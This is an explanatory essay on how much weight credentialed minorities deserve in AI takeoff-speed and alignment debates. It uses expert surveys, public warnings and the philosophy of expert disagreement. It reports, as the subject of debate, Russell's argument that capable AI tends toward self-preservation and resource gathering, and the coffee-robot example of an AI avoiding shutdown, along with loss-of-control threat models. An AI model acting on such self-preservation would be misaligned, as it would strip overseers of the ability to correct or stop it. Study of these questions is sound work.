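# How much should a credentialed minority move beliefs on contested technical AI questions?

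## What do AI experts disagree about, and who is in the minority?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast AI will advance once AI systems can do AI research, and about whether developers can make very capable systems do what people intend. Both disputes depend on technical arguments that few outsiders can assess. Governments, investors and ordinary readers still need a view, and most form one by deciding whom to believe.

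That decision is hard because the usual signs of authority point to different answers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Yann LeCun, who shared the same award, dismisses such fears. The median AI researcher in a large October 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 5%, and panels of forecasters chosen for their past accuracy have given lower estimates. A reader who must settle on one probability has to decide how much weight to give the award, the survey of researchers and the forecasters' record.

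### Takeoff speed and alignment

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The case for a fast takeoff starts from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a better one still. If each generation arrives sooner than the last, progress speeds up until something else limits it, such as computing power or the time experiments take. People who expect a gradual takeoff think those limits will slow progress early. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research now make it plausible. He also argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about how it would turn out. If he is right, even the most distinguished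 experts' estimates of takeoff speed don't rest on an established model.

Even a "gradual" takeoff, as the term is used in this dispute, would be an upheaval. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in a 2018 essay that a takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output has lately taken more than twenty years to double.

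Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has given a well-known argument for why this may fail. Human values are hard to specify, so the objective that developers give a system may not match them. A capable system will tend to protect its own existence and gather resources, since both help with almost any task. And a system that optimises some variables will often push others, including some that people care about, to extreme values if its objective leaves them out. Someone can accept all of this and still think that engineers will catch the faults in time. Whether they do depends partly on takeoff speed, because a faster takeoff leaves less time to notice a misaligned system and correct it.

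### Standing and accuracy

Credentials are publications, citations, awards, posts and years in a field. A track record is a person's past predictions compared with what happened. A domain expert, someone with professional knowledge of a question's subject, may or may not forecast well, so credentials don't guarantee a good track record. A credentialed minority is a smaller group within a field whose members have these credentials but reject the more common view. The term applies whether they are more alarmed than their colleagues or more dismissive.

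Checking a track record requires understanding base rates and calibration. A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If 30 of the last 100 April days in a city were wet, the base rate of rain is 30%. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone does not amount to skill, because a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every April day in that city is well calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days are more likely to be wet.

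The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. Suppose two experts each predict three events, of which two happen. The first gives every event a 90% chance. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.81, for a score of 0.28. The second gives every event a 60% chance, with squared gaps of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.36 and a score of 0.23. Answering 50% every time, which requires no knowledge of the subject, would score 0.25, better than the first expert. Three questions are far too few to rank the experts, though. If all three events had happened, the first expert would have scored much better than the second.

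### What machine-learning authors answered in 2023

The most detailed evidence on what AI researchers think comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed them since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) went to 18,459 working email addresses for people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues, and received 2,778 responses (15%). Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so a single result often rests on a few hundred answers. The answers are now three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since, so they are best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023.

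On takeoff, 299 respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these respondents, 29% put the chance that the argument was broadly correct above 60%, 24% put it at about even, and 47% put it at 40% or less. Sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so those leaning against the argument clearly outnumbered those leaning towards it.

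Only a minority believed in a fast takeoff in 2023, but belief in an eventual one was common. A separate group of respondents considered a world that already had "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median chance of a dramatic speed-up in global technology, for example by a factor of ten, was 20% within two years of reaching that level and 80% within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60% over the same periods.

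Researchers who dismissed the alignment problem were in the minority. AI Impacts showed respondents Russell's argument and asked whether it described an important problem. Only 14% said the problem was unimportant or not real, while 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. 57% said it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 13% said it was easier or much easier. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. Many researchers evidently thought the problem was real and hard but not pressing, a view that doesn't fit the usual division into two camps.

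The answers about extinction need more careful interpretation because they varied with the question's wording. AI Impacts used three wordings to ask for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity.

| Wording | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
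| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of AI extinction, so it cannot be more probable than AI extinction overall. Yet the median answer was twice as high when the question specified loss of control, so these medians are not precise measurements of belief.

The means are higher than the medians because a sizeable group of respondents gave high estimates. For the first wording, half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the mean to reach 16.2%. Summarising the field by its mean instead of its median therefore makes the reported risk about three times as large.

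Questions about timing had the same weakness. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, combined individual forecasts and got a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When they asked a different set of respondents about the automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 2116. They could not explain the gap of about seventy years, though they suggest several ways people may have read the two questions differently. They also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting. A later section covers how the survey's dates have fared.

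Many respondents were both hopeful and worried, so the same researcher can be counted in either group. Grace and colleagues report that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

A minority position can also become a mainstream one quickly. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060, but by 2023 it had moved to 2047. A researcher who forecast 2047 in 2022 expected it much sooner than the field did, but a year later the same forecast matched the combined one. Researchers also may not know where they stand. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical colleague about these dates, although individual forecasts ranged very widely.

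### Seniority and opinion

AI Impacts checked whether junior researchers are more alarmed about AI than the most accomplished ones. For several overlapping groups, it calculated the share who gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
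| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

Citation counts make almost no difference, as the most cited researchers, with over 10,000 citations, are within two points of the whole sample. Experience matters more, and researchers with two decades in the field are less concerned than the whole sample by about ten points. They might be wiser for having watched earlier waves of excitement fade, or they might equally be attached to an older picture of what AI can do. We can't tell which from the table. Either way, the most experienced group is split almost evenly, so there is little basis for saying that they have settled the matter.

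Seniority hardly affected answers to this question, but background did affect answers to others. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had taken their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence eleven years earlier than other respondents. No obvious difference in technical knowledge would explain this gap, which suggests that researchers' answers depend on more than their expertise.

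The most common complaint about the survey is that 85% of the people with working addresses did not answer, and worried researchers may have been keener to take part. Authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the people contacted in general, but the table shows that more and less cited respondents held similar views, so this gap cannot have shifted the result much. AI Impacts also offered $50 for taking part, which should have drawn in some people with no strong feelings. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,704 answered the question about long-run outcomes, so hardly anyone skipped it for lack of interest. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace argues that misunderstandings, caused partly by the team's overly brief description of the method, have led people to underrate it. The table still cannot rule out a difference in opinion between responders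 and non-responders of equal seniority.

### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner than we thought" refers to a further shift towards earlier dates, which began between 2022 and 2023.

A group at University College London reached a more reassuring conclusion. According to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and the answers did not centre on existential threats. This may not conflict with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance when asked for a number and still name misinformation or the misuse of data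 as their biggest worry. The UCL team values the answers for what they reveal about researchers' present concerns, not for their power to predict.

When the same UCL team asked about the pace of development, four in ten researchers said that AI should not be developed as fast as possible and 29% said that it should, Tech Brew (2025) reported. The team complained that a few powerful people, some of them heads of AI companies, were drowning out a wide range of views in the field. Anyone who judges expert opinion from interviews and social media can therefore mistake a minority on either side for a majority.

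Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems. Sandle interprets this as a sign that unease has spread well beyond a small group of safety campaigners. An earlier survey, by AI Impacts in 2023, asked which pace of progress over the next five years would leave respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

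Opinion probably moved towards caution between those dates, but it is uncertain by how much, because the 2023 question offered five speeds with no option of stopping and concerned AI progress in general rather than the frontier. Preferences about pace are also weaker evidence about risk than they seem. One researcher may want to slow down because of a 2% chance of catastrophe, another because of jobs, and a third may think the danger is large but want their own country to get there first. The November 2026 result is a sign that worry is no longer a fringe position among researchers, but it can't be converted into a probability.

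### Laboratory staff and alignment specialists

Most authors at machine-learning conferences do not work at the companies that build the largest AI systems, and most do not work on alignment. Those who do either tend to expect more from AI and to fear it more.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier laboratories were. The difference has at least two possible explanations. Laboratory staff see unreleased systems and internal results, which is a reason to give their view more weight. They also chose to work at companies founded on the expectation of very powerful AI, and many have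 careers and shares that depend on it, which is a reason to give their view less weight. Interviews with 25 people, picked for their prominence, cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

A larger group, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, has since raised a similar concern. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, they wrote that automated AI research carries a real risk of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such work. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, co-founders of OpenAI, were among those who added comments. One published comment refers to "the coming intelligence explosion" as something to prepare for, whereas fewer than a third of the 2023 respondents had rated the argument for one as likely.

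The signatories made a narrower claim than the one in that comment. They said that the amount of acceleration is hard to predict, and they asked for the means to slow down without asking anyone to do so yet. The list of names shows that more than a thousand people inside the companies were concerned enough to sign, but not how many of their colleagues read the text and declined. The older Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from May 2023, has a similar limit. Its signatories, including Hinton, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, which someone could sincerely believe whether they put that risk at 1% or 90%.

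Some alignment researchers at the laboratories have estimated the risk of human extinction. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% but described the risk from present models as low. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported the same month that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction and called that "ridiculously high".

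Alignment researchers have thought about whether advanced AI is dangerous for longer than almost anyone. But people join the field because they already believe the danger is serious, so the researchers' agreement with one another partly reflects who applies for the job. Selection skews the wider field the other way, since a student who becomes convinced that advanced AI is dangerous has a reason not to spend a career making it more capable. Even so, the two groups are closer than public argument suggests. Grace and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of machine-learning authors, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. An alignment researcher who gives an estimate of "at least 10%" in 2026 would have been in a large minority of the general field in 2023, and on one wording in a slight majority.

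### Where the best-known people stand

The public dispute mostly runs through a handful of names. Their views change, so each of the positions below carries a date.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. That December he put the risk at 10% to 20%, which is above the median of the 2023 survey and close to its mean. His estimate is fairly ordinary among the worried half of his field, though newspapers tend to present him as a dissenter. His standing and his willingness to talk distinguish him from the others in that group.

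Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, is also alarmed about AI. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which was written for governments and reviews the evidence. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI systems which explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own.

LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of AI as a threat to humanity's existence was "complete B.S." He holds that language models of the present kind will not reach human-level intelligence, and in late 2025 he left Meta to found a company around a different approach. He also holds that engineers will gradually make advanced AI safe, as they did with jet engines. This second claim is about alignment, and he could be right about it and wrong about the first, or the reverse. Only a small share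 of the 2023 respondents agree with him on alignment, if the 14% who thought Russell's problem unimportant or unreal are the right comparison. By that measure, LeCun belongs to a credentialed minority as much as anyone on the alarmed side does.

The three men shared the Turing Award for the same body of work on neural networks, but they split two to one, so a reader cannot use the award alone to decide which of them to follow.

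Christiano helped develop the method of training language models on human judgements of their answers, and has long been one of the more measured voices among alignment researchers. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The quoted phrase contains no figure, but its time scale is much shorter than Hinton's thirty years or the hundred years in one of the AI Impacts questions.

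Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, holds the most extreme view. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods will cause human extinction. Such near-certainty is rare even among alignment researchers. Yudkowsky has no degree and little conventional academic standing, so he is not part of a credentialed minority. A reader who goes strictly by credentials will give weight to Hinton and almost none to Yudkowsky, although Yudkowsky was warning about misaligned superhuman AI two decades before Hinton left Google to do the same.

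## What can a non-expert go on when experts disagree?

Credentials are only one of the things a reader can use to choose between experts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence open to someone who can't judge the technical question directly:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- the number of other experts on each side
- appraisals by other experts, including credentials
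- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman asked whether this evidence could justify trusting one expert over another, or whether a layperson's trust is always blind. He concluded that all five kinds can help, but that laypeople will often have too little evidence.

Goldman defined an expert as someone who holds far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. By that definition there may be no experts on takeoff speed, since nobody has seen a takeoff. He also allowed a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it, whether or not the expert's own conclusions are right. Hinton and LeCun are both experts in this weaker sense, but that doesn't make either of them reliable on the question a reader cares about.

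### Judging the arguments

Goldman calls an expert's claim "esoteric" if only specialists can check it and "exoteric" if anyone can. Most premises of a technical argument are esoteric, such as an estimate of the computing power a self-improving AI would need. But anyone can assess LeCun's comparison between AI and jet engines. Engineers made jet engines safe over decades by studying failures, none of which threatened everyone at once. The comparison therefore depends on whether people would survive the first serious failures of a very capable AI and learn from them. A layperson may not know the answer, but has found a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute.

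Laypeople can also watch how well each side answers the other. Goldman thought that if one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even for a listener who can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct. In a 2019 Facebook exchange with Russell, LeCun argued that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone built it in. Russell replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. Both men had replies, so Goldman's test doesn't favor either, but the exchange narrows the dispute to whether engineers can write safeguards that still work on a system more capable than they are.

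Goldman put less trust in quick, smooth answers because either knowledge or practice at debating can produce them. This caution applies to anyone who knows the AI dispute mainly from podcasts and stage debates.

### Appraisals by other experts

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. Established researchers certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and accepted the claims that the field considers fundamental. A reader who counts the experts on each side and then gives the majority extra weight for its degrees is therefore partly counting the same agreement twice. A profession can also certify its members without having much skill. Goldman's example is the mental health profession, whose expertise the psychologist Robyn Dawes had questioned.

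A credentialed minority is unusual because the field has given credentials to people whose conclusions it rejects. If researchers honour a colleague they already know is a dissenter, they must be judging ability more than agreement. Hinton's Turing Award doesn't fit this case, because he received it years before he began warning the public. The award, which he shared with Bengio and LeCun, is strong evidence that all three understand how neural networks learn, but much weaker evidence that any of them can predict takeoff speed. A later section covers whether credentials predict accuracy.

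### When numbers count

The number of experts on each side matters only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many followers there are.

He proves this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that expert X believes a claim, and that a reader has already taken this into account. When expert Y turns out to believe it too, the reader should multiply the odds on the claim by a further ratio:

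P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

A blind follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement doesn't change the odds. The same holds for a follower who agrees 80% of the time, if that rate is the same in both cases. Y's agreement counts only if Y is less likely to agree with X when X is mistaken. That could be because Y reached the conclusion in another way, such as by a separate experiment, or checked X's reasoning and would have caught some errors. A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one. Goldman would not advise a layperson to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

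Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that followers' agreement can add support. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, recount his example of people who accept whatever a certain meteorologist forecasts. These people may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging meteorologists, and if so, their trust is a reason to believe the forecast. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013. An expert who relies entirely on a colleague's word may still have assessed the colleague's reliability, watched for signs of error and compared the conclusion with what they already knew. She holds that agreement reached this way adds support, and that someone who merely parrots a colleague is not rational enough to count as an equal.

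In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett handles these cases by asking whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. If a reader already knows that the followers vetted the meteorologist and approved, the vetting is the evidence, and their agreement about tomorrow's rain adds nothing. If the reader didn't know how the vetting went, their agreement reveals the result and should count. This seems the best resolution of the dispute because it gives credit for checking without giving the followers' view more weight merely because there are more of them.

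Combining some of Barnett's figures shows how much difference checking makes. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly five times in six. A reader who starts at 50% and hears the expert say yes should move to 83%. A second expert then agrees.

| How the second expert reached the answer | Likelihood ratio added | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the first expert | 1 | 83% |
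| Copied, but would have corrected half of any mistakes | 2 | 91% |
| Worked independently and is equally reliable | 5 | 96% |

People can also hold dependent opinions without having met. In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people tell a chicken's sex by the way it struts, and one person tells it by the way it moves its head. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say male and the one person says female, the chance that the chicken is male is 50%, because only two methods were used. Researchers who all expect a fast takeoff because of the same argument about recursive self-improvement are like the millions, and so are sceptics who all reason that earlier waves of excitement about AI faded.

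Lougheed, in *The Epistemology of Agreement and the Independence Thesis*, objects that scientists rarely work independently of their peers' research, so requiring independence would also make the consensus on evolution and climate change count for less. Goldman's requirement of partial independence largely avoids this problem. Climate scientists build on one another's work, but they also have thermometers, satellites and ice cores that could have given conflicting results. Researchers have far fewer separate ways to measure the likely speed of an AI takeoff, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

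Coady accepts that copying can make agreement misleading, and draws on economists' work on information cascades. When people decide in turn and can see earlier decisions, it may be sensible for each to follow the others and ignore their own information. A long run of agreement can then rest on what the first few people knew. A public letter can have the same problem if later signatories join because they trust the famous names at the top.

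### How many independent experts is a crowd worth?

Most real experts are neither clones nor fully independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information is lost when experts tend to make the same mistakes. In the simplest case, n experts estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two experts have the same correlation, ρ. This is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If the variance of one expert's error is σ², the variance of the error in the group's average is

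σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

For m independent experts it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, the number of independent experts who would carry as much information as the group:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the group grows, m approaches 1 ÷ ρ but never exceeds it.

| Experts consulted | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
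| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.98 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between experts is 0.5, a group of any size is worth no more than two independent experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, but adds that agreement between experts varies greatly by field.

Suppose 100 AI researchers split 80 to 20 on whether alignment is a serious problem. If the correlation within each camp is 0.5, the majority counts as 1.98 independent experts and the minority as 1.90, so the four-to-one lead almost disappears. If the minority come from varied backgrounds and their correlation is only 0.2, they count as 4.2 experts and outweigh the majority. But if they trained together, read the same few authors and have a correlation of 0.8, they count as only 1.2. Small groups of dissenters are often close-knit,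 so a minority can't assume that the formula favours it. Alignment researchers have relied on a small set of funders, online forums and founding texts, while machine-learning academics share textbooks, conferences and memories of past disappointments.

These figures are only a rough guide. The formula applies to an average of numerical estimates, but the two camps here are people grouped by their conclusions, and both camps can share the same errors. Nobody can measure ρ for a question that is still open, so a reader has to guess it from similar questions with known answers. Even so, if ρ is only 0.1, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most ten independent experts, so the difference between a hundred researchers and a thousand should hardly affect anyone's beliefs.

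### Interests and the September 2026 warnings

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap might be because companies fund studies of their more promising drugs, but a layperson who knew only the source of funding would still be right to trust the companies' studies less.

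People in the AI dispute have differing financial interests. Many AI company staff hold shares that gain value if investors expect powerful AI and lose value if governments halt its development. LeCun's new company stands to gain if progress in language models stalls. Alignment organisations depend on donors who think the danger from AI is serious. Goldman warned that a whole research community may exaggerate its case to win funding, and that outsiders find this harder to detect than one person's bias.

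Testimony against a person's own interest is harder to dismiss. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans' in the next 10 years* that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction above 10%, but said the company was "trying its best". Chivers reported on 10 September that leading figures in AI, including Christiano, had backed Hubinger's warning.

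Coxon's statement is the more informative of the two Anthropic warnings. Leaving a job and publicly accusing two former employers can damage a career, so Coxon was probably sincere. Coxon researched how to make models more capable, so the warning can't be explained by the tendency of worried people to choose alignment work. Part of the accusation was about how the companies behave, which staff can see for themselves, but none of this makes Coxon good at forecasting superintelligence.

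Hubinger's warning was less of a break with his employer, because Anthropic also says publicly that advanced AI could be very dangerous. Warning about what AI may soon be able to do can even help an AI company by persuading investors that its products will be powerful. Hubinger's estimate still deserves attention because he works on the problem every day, but it should get little extra weight as a statement against his own interest.

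Selection weakens both warnings. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and one in 1,000 would resign in public alarm if the danger were low, but three in 1,000 if it were high. The chance of at least one such resignation is 95% if the danger is low and almost 100% if it is high, so learning that someone has resigned is hardly evidence of high danger. The total number would be more useful, since a reader should expect about three resignations if the danger is low and nine if it is high. For the same reason, the 1,386 signatures on the July 2026 statement are harder to attribute to a few unusually worried people, although the signatories made a more limited claim.

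The people who spoke in September also belong to overlapping circles. Chivers notes that Christiano wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The September statements came within days of each other. Anyone who already knew Christiano and Hubinger were worried could have predicted they would agree, so by Barnett's test their agreement adds little evidence. Christiano's judgement that a catastrophic loss of control could come "in the very near term" was harder to predict, and such a change in someone known for measured views is better evidence than another endorsement.

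The same test should apply to experts who dismiss the danger. A reader learns little when the founder of a company building an alternative to language models says that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. An alignment researcher who said the danger had been overstated, and gave up a job over it, would deserve more attention.

### Track records

Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Many claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone, so a layperson can judge an expert's answers even to questions the layperson couldn't have answered. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and check. If an expert is repeatedly right in this way, especially on questions with many possible answers, luck is an unlikely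 explanation. Proven experts can then vouch for people they have trained or assessed.

Claims about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date can be checked when that date arrives. A prediction of human extinction can't be checked in time for anyone to use the result, and a prediction about takeoff speed can be checked only once a takeoff is under way. Any track record used to judge experts on these disputes therefore has to come from other questions. Later sections cover what such records show and whether skill on those questions carries over to these disputes.

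### Should disagreeing experts move towards each other?

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two equally good judges disagree. Littlejohn (2014), in *A Note Concerning Conciliationism and Self-Defeat*, explains that an epistemic peer is someone known to have the same evidence as oneself and to be equally responsible and intelligent. In the broad sense of disagreement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, two researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and 20% disagree, even though both think catastrophe is unlikely.

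Conciliationists hold that peers who disagree should move their beliefs towards each other's. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are usually equally accurate, each should become much less confident in their answer. Christensen adds that neither may use the disputed reasoning to dismiss the other. Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as one's own. Giving one's own conclusions more weight would allow someone to decide, absurdly, that they were the better judge just because the peer often disagreed with them.

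Thomas Kelly's total-evidence view is that the original evidence still counts after peers discover that they disagree. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one peer says 20% while the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both move to 50%, as though the peer who judged the evidence correctly had no better grounds than the peer who misjudged it. Kelly thinks the peer who judged it correctly may be justified in moving less.

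The restaurant case supports conciliation because the friends know how accurate they both usually are, and neither has a special reason to trust their own sum this time. Experts on AI rarely have such a record to compare. Elga accepts that in messy disputes people often disagree about so many connected questions that they have no neutral basis for calling each other peers. This fits Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about language models, how AI systems would behave and how well engineers would respond. Critics also object that conciliationism defeats itself, since many able philosophers reject it and a conciliationist should presumably give weight to their view.

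On Kelly's view, an expert could reasonably keep a minority opinion after hearing the majority's, so a dissenter's persistence doesn't by itself show stubbornness. But a layperson can't use this view to tell which expert judged the evidence correctly. The two sides agree that additional opinions matter only so far as they are independent, and Barnett quotes both Elga and Kelly saying so.

### Epistemic modesty and its critics

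Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) extends the case for deference to almost every subject. Lewis argues that people should usually give hardly any weight to the view they find most convincing, and should adopt an idealised consensus of experts instead. His case is strongest where a layperson's judgement is poor and the experts have often had their mistakes corrected. For example, someone with a few hours to spend on a medical question will usually do better by finding out what doctors think than by weighing the studies.

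Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017, argues against this kind of modesty. He says people should ask whether a field's incentives reward getting the answer right. He had believed that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was too tight and was costing the country a great deal, and he took the economy's improvement after the bank loosened its policy as support. In his account, the bank's decision-makers had little to gain personally from being right, so their authority was weak evidence. He also suspects that modesty appeals to people partly because they are anxious about status, although that would not make it wrong.

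The Bank of Japan example is less of a problem for modesty than it looks, because some professional economists had made the same criticism. Yudkowsky was choosing between experts, and Lewis's rule could also allow that if the critics had the better record. But Yudkowsky's question about incentives is worth asking about AI research. The field rewards publications, benchmark scores and products, and researchers don't lose their jobs for estimating extinction risk poorly. The majority's view on that risk therefore deserves less deference than its view on how to train a network.

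The same criticism applies to Yudkowsky's own side, since alignment researchers don't lose their jobs for poor estimates of extinction risk either. Bad incentives are a reason to trust a majority less, but they don't make any particular dissenter more likely to be right. Cranks in every field can complain about the establishment's incentives, and many are wrong about the science even though that complaint is correct.

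Lewis's rule has a different weakness in the AI dispute because it depends on whom the reader counts as an expert. Machine-learning authors, laboratory staff, alignment researchers and proven forecasters give different answers, and a reader who picks one group or weights them all has already made the contested judgement. Modesty can still rule out some positions. It is hard to see how a non-expert could be nearly certain of either safety or doom when each of these groups is divided.

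Modesty also makes opinions harder to combine. If experts adjust their estimates towards one another before stating them, anyone who then averages the estimates counts the common view several times over. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping two numbers separate. A person might say that a claim is 80% likely "by my lights" but 60% likely once they account for what their peers think. The 80% is more useful to publish because others can combine it with their own evidence, while the 60% is the better guide to the person's own decisions. The AI Impacts questions asked for only one number, so some respondents may have adjusted their answers towards their colleagues' views while others did not.

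## Do publications, awards and seniority predict accuracy?

Most people choose which experts to defer to by their publications, awards and years in the field. To test whether these credentials predict accuracy, several research teams have asked experts questions with checkable answers and compared their scores. Among people who already work in a field, those with stronger credentials seem to be at most slightly more accurate.

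### Reputation among life scientists

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested 123 specialists in subjects such as epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants described their training, experience and current role. Each then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer questions about the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average rating they received from the others.

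Each group then answered five to ten factual questions whose correct answers came from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. For each quantity, participants gave a lowest and a highest realistic value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. They saw one another's estimates, usually discussed them with a facilitator, and answered again in private. Burgman and colleagues scored the best guesses on a scale that kept one extreme answer from dominating the result.

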